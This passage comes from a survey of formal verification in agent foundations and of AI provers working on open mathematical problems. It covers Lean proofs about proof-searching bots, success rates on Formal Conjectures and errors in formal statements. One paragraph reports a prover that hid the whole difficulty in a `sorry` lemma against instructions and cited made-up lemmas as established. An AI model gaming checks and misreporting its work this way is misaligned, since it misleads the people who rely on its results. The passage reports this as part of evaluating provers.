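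For p = 5 and nine neurons, the network has 135 parameters, and the conjecture is a closed statement once someone specifies the ball. Refuting it would require one exact solution of another form whose coefficient is no larger than that of any wave solution in the ball.

A formal file could define λ as the limit of log v(ε)/log ε, which requires volumes and limits but no resolution of singularities. Proving that the limit exists and is rational for every analytic loss requires Hironaka's theorem. For a particular polynomial, a prover could instead supply the change of coordinates, such as a = u, b = uv, and check it directly.

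## What has been machine-checked and what automated provers have solved

Several results in agent foundations have machine-checked proofs, most of them in Lean. The most developed work concerns programs that, like FairBot, cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (ICML 2026) formalizes nine programs for games in which players can search, up to a limit, for proofs about each other. People first proved the outcomes of all 45 pairings, including each program against itself, and an AI pipeline then reproved 40 of the outcomes without help.

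*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies the exact logic in which such programs search for proofs. Earlier work on bounded searches assumed only that the logic was efficient enough. That is sufficient to show that two bounded FairBots cooperate, but other outcomes depend on the exact lengths of certain proofs. The new logic, S, adds to PA two constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom stating that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

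### An open problem settled by symmetry

With S fixed, Duclaux and colleagues settled what DupocBot and CupodBot do against each other when both have the same limit k on proof length, a question that Andrew Critch and colleagues had left open in 2022. DupocBot is a bounded FairBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

1. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof in S gives another proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the constants alike.
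2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Exchanging the actions turns this claim into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is the claim that CupodBot tries to prove.
3. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had a proof that it cooperates. This is impossible, because S proves only true statements.
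5. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The result holds for every k, but the argument depends on the symmetry of S. If the axiom defined "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, swapping the constants would make the axiom false, and step 1 would fail.

The formalization is about 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, using definitions and statements that people had designed. To accept the results, a sceptical reader only has to check ten definitions, including those of proof length and of running a program, and trust the underlying library, *Foundation*, by Saito and Noguchi. That library contains Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the logic of □.

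Some outcomes remain open, including whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot because its search for such a proof fails. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove this, but the proof would have to show, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing. If such a proof exists, then S can also prove, in barely more than k symbols, that no proof of about k symbols leads to a contradiction. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has settled whether S can do that.

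They proved that DupocBot and CupodTrollBot both cooperate if the short proof exists, and that otherwise DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. They chose this over adding one of the two answers to Lean as an axiom, which would have completed their table of outcomes.

### Other formalizations

Duclaux and colleagues describe an earlier Lean project, ModalAgents, which covers the programs from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Irving announced the proof about debate in 2023 in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling it "a fairly simple theorem". *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes its scope.

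*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility function from conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. Chen, Eltschig and colleagues used an AI system, AxiomProver, to prove Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, then cleaned up the proof by hand. Aumann's theorem says that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes with Lean proofs of part of its theory.

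| Subject | Checked in Lean | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with unlimited proof search | The programs from *Robust Cooperation* | Limits on proof length |
| Programs with limited search | Outcomes for a library of programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot | Which case holds when an outcome depends on the open question about consistency |
| Debate | The main protocol with random human judgments | The cross-examination protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
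| Mathematical logic | The incompleteness theorems and provability logic | Agents |
| Utility | The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Agents with gaps in their preferences |
| Agreement | Aumann's theorem and a version with less than certain beliefs | How people learn each other's probabilities |
| Self-improvement | Several results, including a limit on how many questions a learner must ask a teacher | The standard model of machines with oracles, and some results that depend on it |

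Programmers have also proved Löb's theorem in Agda, another proof assistant. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL on reflection, the step from "this has a proof" to "this is true".

A correct formal proof can matter less to alignment than its presentation suggests. *From Axioms to Algorithms* calls its proof "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment", but the theorem does not show that any trained system meets its conditions, or that people would want the resulting utility function. Thornley proposes agents designed to violate one of those conditions, completeness.

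None of these projects covers logical induction, reflective oracles, infra-Bayesian learning, the power-seeking theorems or the shutdown theorems. One obstacle is the lack of shared definitions. In *lunatic at large's shortform*, a LessWrong user found game theory "almost completely absent" from Mathlib, with only scattered attempts to formalize it elsewhere. The user also urges researchers to start writing formal statements of alignment questions so that AI provers can work on them.

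### How often provers solve open problems

The best evidence of how provers perform on open problems comes from ordinary mathematics. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, in which language models write Lean proofs and use Lean's error messages to correct them. They ran it on 353 formal statements of open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, or 2.5%. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which had two parts each, and two of the nine are variants of the listed problem.

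The system did better on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), proving 44 out of 492, or 8.9%. A language model had translated these conjectures into Lean, and the 44 include only those that people judged to be faithfully translated and previously unproven.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. A researcher who doesn't know which problems are tractable must also pay for the failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the nine solutions would have cost about $12,000 each. A simpler agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean also solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. The team compared the two agents only on these nine problems, which the full system had already solved, so the comparison does not show the simpler agent's success rate on the whole collection.

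When the full system failed, it had often put the entire difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, with `sorry` in place of the lemma's proof. It did this even when instructed not to. It also relied on made-up lemmas that it presented as established in the literature. A reader of an informal proof might miss either problem, but Lean flags the remaining `sorry`.

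One of the system's successes resembles the existence problems in learning theory. It involves games like the one with payoff xy, in which one player tries to lower the payoff and the other tries to raise it. The researchers gave the system a training algorithm with the learning-rate schedule left blank. The system found a schedule and proved that the algorithm then converges at a rate of 1/t after t steps, faster than the previous bound. The statement to be proved included the required rate, so a useless schedule would not have satisfied it.

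Another case needed human help. Ben Green had asked whether two classes of functions are the same. The system solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team found a possible counterexample for these by numerical search, and the system proved it correct.

### Newer results

Progress can be measured on a random sample of 100 open conjectures that *Formal Conjectures* fixed in advance. Its first AI runs, on modest budgets, solved none. In the latest count, 17 were listed as solved. Three of these had already been settled in the literature, which leaves 14 that may be new, 13 of them with formal proofs. Automated provers and people both contributed, so this is not a success rate for AI alone.

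*h1* (2026) reports that a prover of the same name proved eight targets from the collection, two of them only after someone corrected the statements. One of the other six proofs also solves an existence problem, by showing that a certain highly entangled quantum state of nine particles exists.

Formalizing a known proof is easier than finding a new one. On a second sample of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, Claude Opus 5 proved 68% when it could use Lean to check its work and 39% when it had to answer in one attempt. Only half of these statements are research results, and the rest are textbook facts and small tests of definitions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized all seven main theorems of two research papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines. The commercial prover Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

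The most striking announcements do not include a success rate. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), which is almost entirely AI-written by its own account, describes two OpenAI releases that combine long AI-generated arguments with Lean proofs. One, from August 2026, contains ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but OpenAI has not published how many problems it tried. The other concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In October 2026 OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, but not all of them have formal proofs.

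The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, which establishes two of the four alternatives in the official Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. This makes the proof easier to trust, because the wording came from people who were not trying to make this particular proof succeed. Researchers also used existing statements in the collection to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, on polynomial maps, and a solution to the Hopf problem, on the six-dimensional sphere.

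### Does the collection contain alignment problems?

*Formal Conjectures* now contains 7,559 statements, up from 2,615 in May 2026. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures, compared with 1,029 in May. Another 2,923 are research results with known informal proofs, and most of the remaining 2,994 are tests of definitions.

About 62% of the statements concern number theory. The named sources include Erdős's problems, the OEIS, Wikipedia and a list of open quantum problems, but no list of alignment problems. A few alignment problems could be among the 806 statements from individual papers and miscellaneous sources.

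The collection's subject matter partly reflects what Mathlib can express. The maintainers acknowledge this bias and have added their own definitions, including some for Turing machines. Developers already run their provers on the collection, so an alignment researcher who contributed a statement could have several provers attempt it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) took 50 of its 68 conjectures from the collection. It includes the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark states three conjectures, one for each number. This prevents a prover from giving a disguised restatement of the question as its answer.

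### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

An early version of one definition in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x + 1. In Lean, this polynomial also has a coefficient of 0 for x², x³ and every higher power. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. A prover could then have proved that all such polynomials have any given property, because there were none to serve as counterexamples. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the polynomial's degree to be odd.

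An early version of another definition, of groups with polynomial growth, mistakenly excluded every infinite group. It required the number of elements reachable in at most n steps to be bounded by C × nᵈ for every n, including n = 0. The integers should qualify, because at most n steps of +1 or −1 from 0 reach 2n + 1 numbers, which is at most 3n for every n from 1 upwards. But at n = 0 one number is reachable, and the bound is zero unless d = 0. If d = 0, the bound is a constant, which 2n + 1 eventually exceeds. Anyone who had tried to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have found the mistake.

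Of the 291 errors the maintainers have fixed, 252 arose in translating a clear informal statement into Lean. Another 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 from mistakes in the source. Agent foundations may well have a larger share of source errors, because its conjectures have had fewer readers. Kosoy's conjecture about recovering a utility function and the no-coincidence conjecture for n = 1 both failed as originally written, before anyone had translated them.

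Provers can also expose ambiguous wording in a problem. Erdős problem 125 is whether the set of sums a + b has positive density, where a uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b uses only those digits in base 4. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system first settled the question for natural density, which is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit may not exist, even if the fraction always stays above some positive number. The maintainers of the problem list changed "density" to "lower density", which is defined for every set, and the system then proved that the lower density is zero.

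Leaving a hole for the answer creates further risks. Suppose a file asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without specifying the type of number. The answer is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, because Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 when dividing natural numbers. A prover could choose either type. *Formal Conjectures* now fixes the answer's type before the prover sees the problem.

### Checking axioms and definitions

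Programs can detect added axioms reliably. The archive Lean Pool, which Ilin maintains with AI agents, accepts finished projects only if they use no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It is harder to check that a statement's meaning matches its title. Lean Pool also used language models for this check, at a median cost of $0.20 per review in an earlier system and the equivalent of $89 in a later one. The models approved most submissions, but Ilin does not report an independent test of their accuracy.

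*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a Lean formalization, written entirely by language models, of a theorem used to prove a major result in quantum complexity theory. Automated checks confirmed that the proof of the main theorem used only the standard axioms and left no step unproven. The team and one of the original paper's authors then read the main statement and every definition it depends on, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions.

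Formal proofs also need maintenance. When Lean Pool moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling, and AI agents had to repair them. The projects broke because the software and libraries they relied on had changed, not because the proofs had become false.
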